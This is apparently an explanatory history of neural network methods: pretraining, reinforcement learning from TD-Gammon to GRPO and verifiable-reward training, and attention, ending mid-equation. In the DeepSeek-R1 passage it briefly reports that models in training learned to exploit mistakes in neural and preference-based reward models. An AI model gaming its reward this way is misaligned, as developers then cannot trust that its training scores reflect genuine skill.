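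The change was quick. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) reported in *Representation Learning* that layerwise pretraining had won a 2011 contest in applying what a system learned on one task to another. In their 2015 review, LeCun and colleagues wrote that it was needed only for small datasets.

### The branch that survived in language

None of these replacements could learn from unlabelled data. Image researchers could manage without it once they had ImageNet's labelled images. Many language tasks had only small labelled collections, because trained annotators had to mark grammar or meaning by hand, but unlabelled text was nearly unlimited.

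The line that led to today's language models began before 2006. In 2003, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next word of a text. It represented each word by a list of numbers, now known as a word vector or embedding, which it learned along with the other weights. In 2008, Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston used unlabelled text to help with several other tasks. They took short windows of text from Wikipedia and replaced the middle word with a random one. If f is the network's score for a window, the loss was

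max(0, 1 − f(real) + f(corrupted)),

which is zero once the real window scores at least 1 higher than the corrupted one. To do this well, the network has to give similar vectors to words that fit in similar places. Their later system, SENNA, shared its word vectors across tasks such as tagging parts of speech and recognising names. According to the 2012 review by Bengio and colleagues, it approached or beat the best systems and was much faster than traditional ones.

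Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013, removed the hidden layer and predicted words from their neighbours. This reduced the computation enough to train it on billions of words. Other developers could download the vectors and use them as the first layer of a network for their own task, with random starting weights in the layers above. But a word had the same vector in every context, so the "bank" of a river and a "bank" that lends money began as the same list of numbers.

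Andrew Dai and Quoc Le of Google extended pretraining to the whole network in 2015. They trained a recurrent network either to predict the next word or to read a passage and reproduce it, then used all its weights as the starting point for a text classifier. The second variant is an autoencoder for sequences, but its weights were all trained together rather than layer by layer as in 2006.

Four systems made this the standard approach in 2018:

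- ULMFiT, by Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder, pretrained a recurrent network on Wikipedia, continued on text from the target area and then trained it to classify. In the last stage, it unfroze the layers one at a time from the top down, to avoid wiping out what they had learned.
- ELMo, by Matthew Peters and colleagues, ran recurrent networks over the text in both directions and gave their internal activity to a separate model as input. A word's vector now depended on its sentence.
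- GPT, from OpenAI, pretrained a 12-layer transformer on about 7,000 books. It minimised −Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), the standard loss for predicting each word from those before it, and then fine-tuned the same network for each task.
- BERT, from Google, selected 15% of the words, hid most of them and trained a transformer to recover them from the context on both sides.

In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could do many tasks from a few examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning. By then, pretraining had gone from being a preparation for training to being the main part of it.

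### The return in vision

Image researchers kept using pretraining throughout the 2010s. They routinely started from a network trained on labeled ImageNet images and fine-tuned it for tasks with less data, such as locating objects. They had dropped pretraining without labels, but it returned around 2020 in two forms.

Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise that two altered versions of a picture belong together. In SimCLR, which Ting Chen and colleagues at Google published in 2020, each photograph in a batch appears twice, with different random crops and colour changes. The network turns every version into a vector z. For two versions i and j of the same photograph, the loss is

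−log [exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ)],

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far, and the sum runs over every other version in the batch. The loss falls when i and j move closer together and the other pictures move away. As in Collobert and Weston's method, the network learns by telling a true match from false ones.

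Masked autoencoders use reconstruction instead. A 2021 system by Kaiming He and colleagues hid 75% of the patches in each picture and trained a transformer to fill in the missing pixels. BERT hid only 15% of the words, but neighbouring patches of a photograph are so alike that a network could guess a few missing ones without learning much. Six years earlier, Kaiming He's initialisation rule had helped to make unsupervised pretraining unnecessary in vision.

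### One technique or a shared principle

| | Layerwise pretraining, 2006 | Language model pretraining today |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Model or reconstruct the activity of the layer below | Predict the next token (a word or part of one) |
| Data | Often the task's own training examples with the labels removed | Trillions of tokens of text and code from many sources |
| Unit trained | One layer at a time, with earlier layers frozen | All layers together |
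| Purpose | Better starting weights for one supervised task | General knowledge and skills for many tasks |

The two methods differ on every row, so the shared principle returned with a new procedure. In the digit experiments of Larochelle and colleagues, every image used for pretraining also had a label, which the first stage ignored. The purpose of pretraining there was to make a deep network trainable, whereas language researchers wanted to learn from unlabelled text.

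Some of the later work descended directly from the earlier work. Larochelle and colleagues listed Collobert and Weston's system among the applications of deep networks, so people at the time saw the two as related. The 2018 GPT paper named Dai and Le's work and ULMFiT as its closest predecessors, but also cited earlier research on unsupervised pretraining for images. The BERT paper compared its objective with the denoising autoencoder, and He and colleagues described the masked autoencoder as a form of denoising autoencoder. These later researchers inherited the two-stage plan of pretraining and fine-tuning, and the trick of damaging an input and training a network to restore it.

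The objective used to train today's language models arose separately from layer-by-layer pretraining. In 1951, Claude Shannon measured how well people could predict the next letter of English text, and Bengio and colleagues' neural language model appeared three years before the first layerwise paper. Something like GPT would therefore probably have appeared without the 2006 work, though perhaps later, since that work drew people and money back to deep networks.

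One part of the old procedure did return nearly unchanged, in a different role. Alignment researchers train sparse autoencoders to find out what a language model has learned. These small networks represent the model's internal activity as a few active features. Like the autoencoders of 2006, they learn to reconstruct the activity of a frozen layer, but the researchers study the resulting features instead of building another layer on them.

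### The dispute over pretraining's future, 2024–2026

In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet and former chief scientist of OpenAI, said in a talk at the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as people knew it would end. He argued that computing power keeps growing but the supply of training data does not, because there is only one internet.

Progress over the following year seemed to support this, because much of it came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures of ability around the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning and let models write out long chains of reasoning. These two changes came within a few months of each other, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

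OpenAI later published the log-perplexity of its models before any reinforcement learning, which makes it possible to look at pretraining alone. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct next token, averaged over a text. Pretraining minimises this same loss, but here it is measured on text kept out of training. A value of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the correct token.

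oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of an analysis by Anthropic, sets some of these losses beside scores on an index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 had more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o and scored far higher, with almost the same loss as GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four but scored below o1 and o3. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining had changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except that GPT-4.5 was larger. Pretraining's results at the end of 2025 gave some grounds for thinking it was nearly exhausted.

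The loss then fell sharply. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the post in which OpenAI released the data, describes pretraining as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, and most other methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence this produces. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability given to the correct token therefore rose by about 17% a year in relative terms, instead of 2%. This is surprising because each further reduction in loss usually takes a larger increase in computing power than the one before.

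In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues for a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. This fits the dates well, since the bend in the curve coincides with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as the product of two years of research. If so, the flat stretch reflects one company's difficulties and the steep one includes a backlog of improvements, so neither shows the underlying rate of progress. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against computing power instead of time, which would help to test this explanation.

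The measurements are also open to question. Mowshowitz reports a concern that they may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of test text, which comes from its own code, is small. Broader capability indexes did not show the same break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR researchers' hypothesis that this mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, which the loss does not measure.

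*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) has since published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time, though the two companies' losses are not directly comparable because each measured them on its own code. The claim that pretraining was finished by 2024 was therefore wrong, at least for these two companies. Sutskever's actual words were more careful and could still prove right about the procedure if developers come to rely on something other than internet text. Raschka, who had maintained throughout 2025 that pretraining was not levelling off, thinks it had merely become "boring" next to reinforcement learning.

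## Reinforcement learning from backgammon to language models

The reinforcement learning that overshadowed pretraining in 2025 had earlier gone through a long decline. In the early 1990s, a neural network trained with reinforcement learning played backgammon almost as well as the best humans. Most reinforcement learning researchers then avoided neural networks until about 2013. Language model developers later went through a shorter cycle. They adopted a complicated reinforcement learning algorithm, and in 2023 many dropped reinforcement learning altogether. It returned a year later with methods close to one from 1992.

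### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a network with one hidden layer that estimated the likely result from a backgammon position. To choose a move, the program scored every legal one and took the best. It started with random weights and learned by playing both sides. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the change in the weights after each turn as

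Δw = α(Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λ^(t−k) ∇Yₖ,

where Yₜ is the estimate at turn t, α is a small step size, ∇Yₖ is the slope of the estimate for position k with respect to the weights, and the sum runs over all positions up to t. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. If the estimated chance of winning rises from 50% to 60% in one turn, the update raises the estimates for the positions that led there. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of Yₜ₊₁.

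A TD-Gammon network with 40 hidden units, trained on 200,000 games with only the raw board as input, matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Adding Neurogammon's hand-designed features made TD-Gammon much stronger. In late 1991, it lost to three leading players by 13 points over 51 games. A later version lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

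Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers went less well. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues described a widespread belief that the approach worked only in backgammon, perhaps because the dice forced the program to explore (*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2013). Pollack and Blair argued that the learning algorithm had not been essential (*Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, 1996). They added random noise to a network's weights, played the altered copy against the original, and moved the original 5% of the way towards the copy if the copy won most of the games. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against a benchmark program called Pubeval, and their best players won about 45%.

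Tesauro then ran the 1992 networks on the same benchmark and reported in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”* (1998) that one with the same number of hidden units won nearly 56% of its games. That is a large difference by the standards of tournament ratings, so the algorithm did matter, but the cruder method could hardly have learned a respectable game unless backgammon was unusually easy to learn by self-play. Draws are impossible, even random play eventually ends, and a lucky roll can reverse the lead until late in the game.

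### Why the estimates can run away

Theory gave researchers another reason for caution. In the mid-1990s, Leemon Baird, and then John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy, showed that value estimates could grow without limit. The textbook writers Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto later named the dangerous combination the "deadly triad":

- Function approximation: the same weights produce the values of many states, so correcting one value changes others.
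- Bootstrapping: the target for one estimate is partly another estimate, as in TD-Gammon.
- Off-policy data: the training examples come from a different way of acting, or policy, than the one whose value the system is estimating.

An example with two states and one weight, w, shows how they interact. The estimated value of state A is w and that of B is 2w. Moving from A to B earns no reward, and the true value of both states is zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90% as much, so the target for A is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which is 0.8w above the current estimate. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is w + 0.1 × 0.8w = 1.08w. But this raises B's estimated value too, so the target rises by more than A's estimate does. After 100 updates, w is about 2,200 times (1.08¹⁰⁰) its original value.

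Removing any one of the three elements stops the growth. If A and B had separate values, A's would settle at 0.9 times B's. Without bootstrapping, the target for A would be the actual reward that followed, 0, and each update would multiply w by 0.9. With on-policy data, the system would also learn from what happens after B. If the game ends there without a reward, the target for B is 0. B's value changes twice as fast as w, so the update gives w + 0.1 × 2 × (0 − 2w) = 0.6w. One update at each state then multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6, or about 0.65.

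*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says such divergence occurs because bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise a fixed objective. Each update also changes the target, whereas ordinary gradient descent lowers a loss function that stays the same.

According to *Learning to Play*, most research then turned for some time to linear function approximators, which multiply fixed features by weights and add up the results. These have better guarantees, but only with on-policy data, and the example above is itself linear. TD-Gammon had learned on-policy, so it never combined all three elements. Researchers gave up learned features by switching to linear methods, but still faced the danger from off-policy learning.

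### Deep Q-networks

In 2013, Mnih and colleagues at the London company DeepMind combined all three elements on purpose. Their deep Q-network (DQN) played Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. It estimated Q(s, a), the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, moves this estimate towards

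r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state.

DQN had a replay memory, an idea Long-Ji Lin had published in the early 1990s. DQN stored the last million steps of play and trained on random samples of them. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, and a change in the policy changes which frames come next. If the program starts moving left, for instance, most of its new examples come from the left of the screen. Random samples from a long history are more varied and change less when the policy changes.

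A 2015 version added a target network, a copy of the network that stays fixed for a while and supplies the values of s′. In the two-state example, the target then stays at 1.8 times the old weight, so w approaches that value and stops there until the next copy. With a copy every 100 updates, w grows 1.8-fold in that time instead of 2,200-fold, so the estimates still diverge, but much more slowly.

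The first DQN beat earlier learning methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) extended the test to 49 games with the same design and settings. DQN beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 games and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. It trained on about 38 days of play for each game. It did badly on games that require long plans, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that DQN performed much worse with its replay memory switched off.

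van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, asked why DQN worked when theory gave it no guarantee. They tried 336 settings on 57 games, with three runs of each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Plain Q-learning produced estimates beyond this limit in 61% of runs, and the versions that took their values from a target network were the most stable. Estimates often passed a million and then came back down, and none grew without bound. Theory had correctly identified a danger but not how often it would occur, and researchers had stayed away from neural networks for more than a decade partly because of it.

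DQN also used work from outside reinforcement learning, including rectified units and, in the 2013 version, AlexNet's code for running convolutions on graphics processors. As with pretraining, the principle returned with a changed procedure, although most of the changes were old ideas.

### AlphaGo and its limits

DeepMind's AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. It first learned to imitate human experts, and in 2016 it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. A year later, AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, played millions of games against itself and beat the 2016 version by 100 games to 0.

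Go is well suited to reinforcement learning. A program can apply the rules perfectly, so it can look ahead without error and needs only computing time to practise. Every game has a clear winner, and a program playing an equal opponent wins about half the time even if both play badly, so it always has both wins and losses to learn from.

Most tasks outside games have none of these advantages. In 2016, OpenAI released Universe, a collection of games and web tasks in which programs used a simulated keyboard and mouse. A program that starts by pressing keys at random almost never completes a task such as booking a flight, so it gets almost no reward. OpenAI later abandoned the project.

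### Policy gradients and the simple algorithm's return

TD-Gammon and DQN estimate values and act on them. Policy-gradient methods change the policy directly. Ronald Williams, one of the authors of the 1986 backpropagation paper, published the basic version, REINFORCE, in 1992. In a language model, x is the prompt, y is the answer and π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to that answer. Training follows the average, over sampled answers, of

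(R − b) ∇ log π(y|x),

where R is the reward and b is a number called the baseline. Answers with rewards above b become more likely and those below it less likely. Any baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer leaves the average unchanged, because the average of ∇ log π is zero.

But the baseline can greatly reduce the noise. Suppose wrong answers get a reward of 100 and right ones 101. Without a baseline, every sampled answer gets a large push upwards, and the small difference between right and wrong answers emerges only after a great many samples. With b = 100.5, the factors are +0.5 for right answers and −0.5 for wrong ones.

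Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017, was a more elaborate answer to noisy updates. It trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward at each point. The difference between the outcome and this estimate is the advantage, A. PPO also limits how much a single batch can change the policy. If f is the new probability of a token divided by its old probability, PPO maximises

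min(f·A, clip(f, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where "clip" keeps f between the two limits. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, there is nothing to gain from making a token more than 20% likelier than before.

PPO became the usual algorithm for RLHF, but it was expensive and hard to tune. It can require four models in memory at once: the model in training, a frozen copy that limits drift, the reward model and the critic. In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs only the first two. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, its loss is

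−log σ(β log[π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)]),

where σ is the logistic sigmoid, π₀ is the frozen copy and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Training resembles ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of pairs, and developers of many open models, including Zephyr and Mixtral, soon used DPO instead of reinforcement learning. But a model trained on fixed pairs doesn't try new answers and find out whether they are right.

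Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that developers were right to drop PPO but should have kept using reinforcement learning. In their experiments, a basic policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points in win rate. Relying more on the critic's estimates to reduce noise made the results worse, and clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average. They also tested REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which beat both PPO and DPO. RLOO samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others.

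They attributed the earlier failures of REINFORCE on language to models that started with random or weak weights. A pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible next tokens, so its updates are less noisy. The experiments support this explanation but do not prove it, because they varied the algorithm and not the quality of the starting model.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, introduced a similar method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the same month. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but replaces the critic with the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. Suppose 2 of 8 answers are right, and right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The average is 0.25, so the right answers have an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, 0.433, which gives about +1.73 and −0.58. RLOO would give about +0.86 and −0.29,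 which are the advantages before that division multiplied by 8/7. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) notes that developers used reinforcement learning on language models mainly for RLHF until OpenAI released o1 in 2024. The newer approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), trains models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or coding problems with tests.

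OpenAI published few details of o1, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described how DeepSeek trained its system. The company applied GRPO to a pretrained model without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 answers to each. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models at this stage because the model being trained can learn to exploit their mistakes.

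Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model also learned to write much longer answers and to go back and check its work. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the released version, R1, DeepSeek therefore added thousands of readable examples at the start, a reward for keeping to one language, further supervised training and a second round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used rewards based on preferences only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because the model learned to exploit them when they were used for longer.

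In R1's first round, DeepSeek set ε to 10, so a token could become 11 times as likely before clipping took effect. This fits Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that clipping rarely matters, although DeepSeek warned that setting the limit too high could make training unstable.

By 2026, RLVR was a standard part of training for mathematics and programming, usually with GRPO or a variant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that many developers have also stopped penalizing the model for drifting from its starting version. This describes open research better than it does work at the leading American companies, which publish little about their algorithms.

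### What pretraining contributed

The simplest explanation for this success is that pretraining supplied the starting policy that earlier systems lacked. A network choosing at random among 100,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. DeepSeek's model had 15.6% accuracy on AIME before reinforcement learning. At that rate, a group of 16 answers would contain at least one correct answer about 93% of the time.

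Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues tested this more directly in 2025 by giving two small pretrained models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, the same reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle. Qwen, which already checked its work and backtracked more often, improved far more. When the researchers first trained Llama on examples of these habits, reinforcement learning improved it about as much as Qwen, even if the examples reached wrong answers. So the results of reinforcement learning depend heavily on the starting policy, and particular habits in that policy can matter more than correct knowledge.

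A good starting policy is not always necessary, since TD-Gammon and AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and relied on self-play. It isn't sufficient either, since developers had capable pretrained models from 2020 but RLVR became prominent only in late 2024. Stronger base models, longer answers and more computing power probably all contributed to its rise.

If pretraining supplies so much, reinforcement learning may add little that is new. Yang Yue and colleagues argued this in 2025 using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises their finding that RLVR often improved pass@1 but did not expand, and sometimes narrowed, the range of problems that the model could solve with many attempts.

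The choice of measure affects the conclusion. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256). Raising its success rate to 50% makes the model far more useful but only increases pass@256 to nearly 100%. Lucky guesses also raise pass@256. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts.

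On the other side, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) presents theory and experiments in which RLVR strengthens simple skills until the model can combine them into solutions it could not produce before. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that standard RLVR is limited because it gets no learning signal on the hardest problems, where every answer is wrong, and that a suitable sequence of training tasks can overcome this limit.

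Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to find which parts of the answers accounted for the gain. They trained a model with 4 billion weights using GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. They then had the base model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's top choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was at about 4% of positions.

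| Method | Correct on a single attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model with the trained model's tokens at 4% of positions | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The insertions recovered about 90% of the gain. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, against 61.4% for the trained model alone. This suggests the base model could already do most of the reasoning. But each inserted token affects everything after it, and the answers became almost twice as long. Zhang and colleagues also had to consult the trained model at every position, and their simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not have the same effect. Reinforcement learning had taught the model which choice to make at the points that mattered, which is useful even if the base model could already have made each choice. However, the experiment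 used a small model trained for 460 steps, so it is weak evidence about what much longer training can add.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies, which Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel began developing in Berlin in the 1960s, resemble Pollack and Blair's method but combine the results of many altered copies. A common modern version changes the weights by

Δw = (α/nσ) Σᵢ Rᵢεᵢ,

where εᵢ is the random noise in copy i, σ is its scale, Rᵢ is that copy's reward and n is the number of copies. Copies with high rewards pull the weights in their direction. The method needs no backpropagation, and it is easy to divide among many computers. Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI revived it in 2017 and got results on Atari games and simulated robots that were competitive with reinforcement learning, but policy gradients remained the standard.

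In 2025, Xin Qiu and colleagues applied evolution strategies to language models with billions of weights. With only 30 altered copies of the model per step, the method did better than PPO and GRPO on an arithmetic puzzle. The result is surprising because Tesauro had suspected in 1998 that even several thousand weights might be too many to evolve by random changes, but it is too early to call this a return. Pretraining may explain this result too, since Pollack and Blair had found that the better their backgammon network became, the more likely a small random change was to produce a winning challenger.

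## Attention, recurrent networks and their return

Until 2017, the leading systems for translation and language modelling were recurrent networks. Most were long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had published in 1997. The transformer replaced them in most language research within a few years. Recurrence then returned in a simplified form, and by 2025 several companies were building large language models in which most layers were recurrent and the rest used attention.

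### Attention as an addition to a recurrent translator

The neural translators of 2014 consisted of two recurrent networks. An encoder read the source sentence and compressed it into one vector, which was the same size for a sentence of five words as for one of 50. A decoder then wrote the translation from that vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed size of the vector was limiting translation quality, and let the decoder use the whole source sentence again before writing each word.

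Their encoder reads the sentence in both directions and keeps a vector hⱼ for every source word j. To write word i, the decoder goes through three steps:

1. A small network gives each source word a score, eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ), where sᵢ₋₁ is the decoder's current state.
2. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ).
3. The decoder takes the weighted average cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ and uses it, with its state and the previous word, to choose the next word.

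Every step is smooth, so backpropagation can train the scoring network along with everything else, and nobody has to label which French word belongs to which English one. When the system translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it gave the largest weight first to "Area", then to "Economic", then to "European".

Researchers usually measure translations by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. On English to French, the network with attention scored 26.75 and the one without it 17.82. Longer training raised the attention network's score to 28.45, still well short of the 33.30 of Moses, a conventional phrase-based system. It did slightly better than Moses on sentences that contained only words in the network's 30,000-word vocabulary. The comparison between the two networks changed two things at once, since only the attention network read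 the source in both directions. But the plain network got much worse as sentences grew longer and the best attention network didn't, as one would expect if the fixed vector was the problem.

### Why the transformer dropped recurrence

A recurrent network needs its state at one position to compute its state at the next. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 steps in a row, however many processors are available. This wastes much of the capacity of a graphics processor, which is fast because it does thousands of multiplications at once.

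Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and kept the attention. In their transformer, the positions of a text attend to each other. Each position t has a query qₜ, a key kₜ and a value vₜ, three vectors that the network computes by multiplying the position's activity by learned matrices. When the model predicts text from left to right, the output at position t is

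oₜ = Σₛ softmaxₛ(qₜ·kₛ/√d) vₛ,

where the sum runs over all positions s up to t and d is the length of a key. The better the query at t matches the key at s, the more of the value at s goes into the output. Dividing by √d keeps the scores at a sensible size. If the entries of q and k are independent with mean zero and variance 1, their product q·k has variance d, so with d = 64 the scores would typically be around 8 in size. The softmax would then put nearly all the weight on one position and leave almost no gradient for the others.

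During training the whole text is known in advance, so a transformer can compute the outputs for all positions at once. A mask hides the later positions, because otherwise the network could copy the token it is supposed to predict. Computing the outputs in parallel speeds up training but not text generation, where the transformer still has to produce each token before it can compute the next.

Attention also connects any two positions in a single step, whereas a signal in a recurrent network passes through every position in between. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Vaswani and colleagues were translating sentences, which are short, so a self-attention layer usually took less computation than a recurrent one.

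| System | BLEU, English–German | BLEU, English–French | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, Google's recurrent translator with attention | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ (German), 1.4 × 10²⁰ (French) |
| Small transformer | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Large transformer | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The large transformer beat GNMT by 3.8 points on German with the same amount of computation, and by 1.9 points on French with about a sixth as much. The two systems differed in many ways, so the scores don't isolate the effect of removing recurrence. Merity (2019), in *Single Headed Attention RNN*, later got an LSTM with one attention operation to perform nearly as well as a transformer of similar size, which suggests that adding attention mattered more for quality than removing recurrence. The transformer's clearer advantage was training speed, which became more valuable as developers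 trained larger models on more text.

### A matrix memory from the early 1990s

For long texts, the squared cost is a serious problem. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, reduced it by changing the order of the multiplications. The idea is easiest to see if one leaves out the softmax and the scaling. The output is then

oₜ = Σₛ vₛ(kₛ·qₜ) = (Σₛ vₛkₛᵀ) qₜ = Sₜqₜ, with Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ.

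Here vₜkₜᵀ is a matrix that contains every entry of vₜ multiplied by every entry of kₜ. The model no longer has to keep the old keys and values, because the sum of these matrices, S, contains everything it will use from them. Each new token adds its own matrix to S, but the size of S stays fixed. So attention without the softmax is a recurrent network whose memory is the matrix S.

Suppose the values are single numbers and the keys have two entries. Storing 5 under the key (1, 0) and 2 under the key (0, 1) gives S = (5, 2). The query (1, 0) then returns 5 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 5, the correct value. But keys interfere with each other unless they are at right angles, and in two dimensions only two keys can be. If the model now stores 10 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8), S becomes (11, 10) and the query (1, 0) returns 11 instead of 5. Softmax attention avoids this by storing every key and value separately.

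Katharopoulos and colleagues kept the softmax's division by the sum of the weights but replaced exp(q·k) with φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a simple function that keeps the weights positive. To match the exponential exactly, φ would need infinitely many outputs, so with a fixed-size memory, their title's claim that "Transformers are RNNs" is true only of transformers that use a substitute for the usual attention.

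The substitute was faster than softmax attention but not always as accurate. It generated images of handwritten digits 317 times as fast as a standard transformer, with nearly the same fit to the data. However, that transformer recomputed its old keys and values at every step, which practical systems avoid. In speech recognition, the substitute's error rate on speech sounds was 8.08%, compared with 5.12% for softmax attention and 10.94% for an LSTM.

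Schmidhuber had published almost the same update in 1991. In his "fast weight programmer", a slow network, trained by gradient descent, produces two vectors at each step, and the system adds their product to the weights of a second, fast network. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) that these two vectors act as a key and a value. Unlike the 2020 version, the 1991 system passed the fast network's weight matrix through an activation function, had no separate query, and did not divide by the sum of the attention weights.

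Schmidhuber had an obvious stake in this result, but anyone can check the algebra. The result doesn't show that the transformer came from fast weights. Bahdanau and colleagues reached attention by trying to improve a machine translation system, and Vaswani and colleagues built on their line of work. Linear attention looks like a rediscovery. Katharopoulos and colleagues started from kernels, the functions used in support vector machines, and cited no papers on fast weights, but Jimmy Ba and colleagues had already pointed out the equivalence in 2016, according to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022).

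Direct influence is easier to trace from 2021 onwards. Thinking of attention as a memory that the network writes to led Schlag and colleagues to ask how it could correct old entries. Their answer was

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ,

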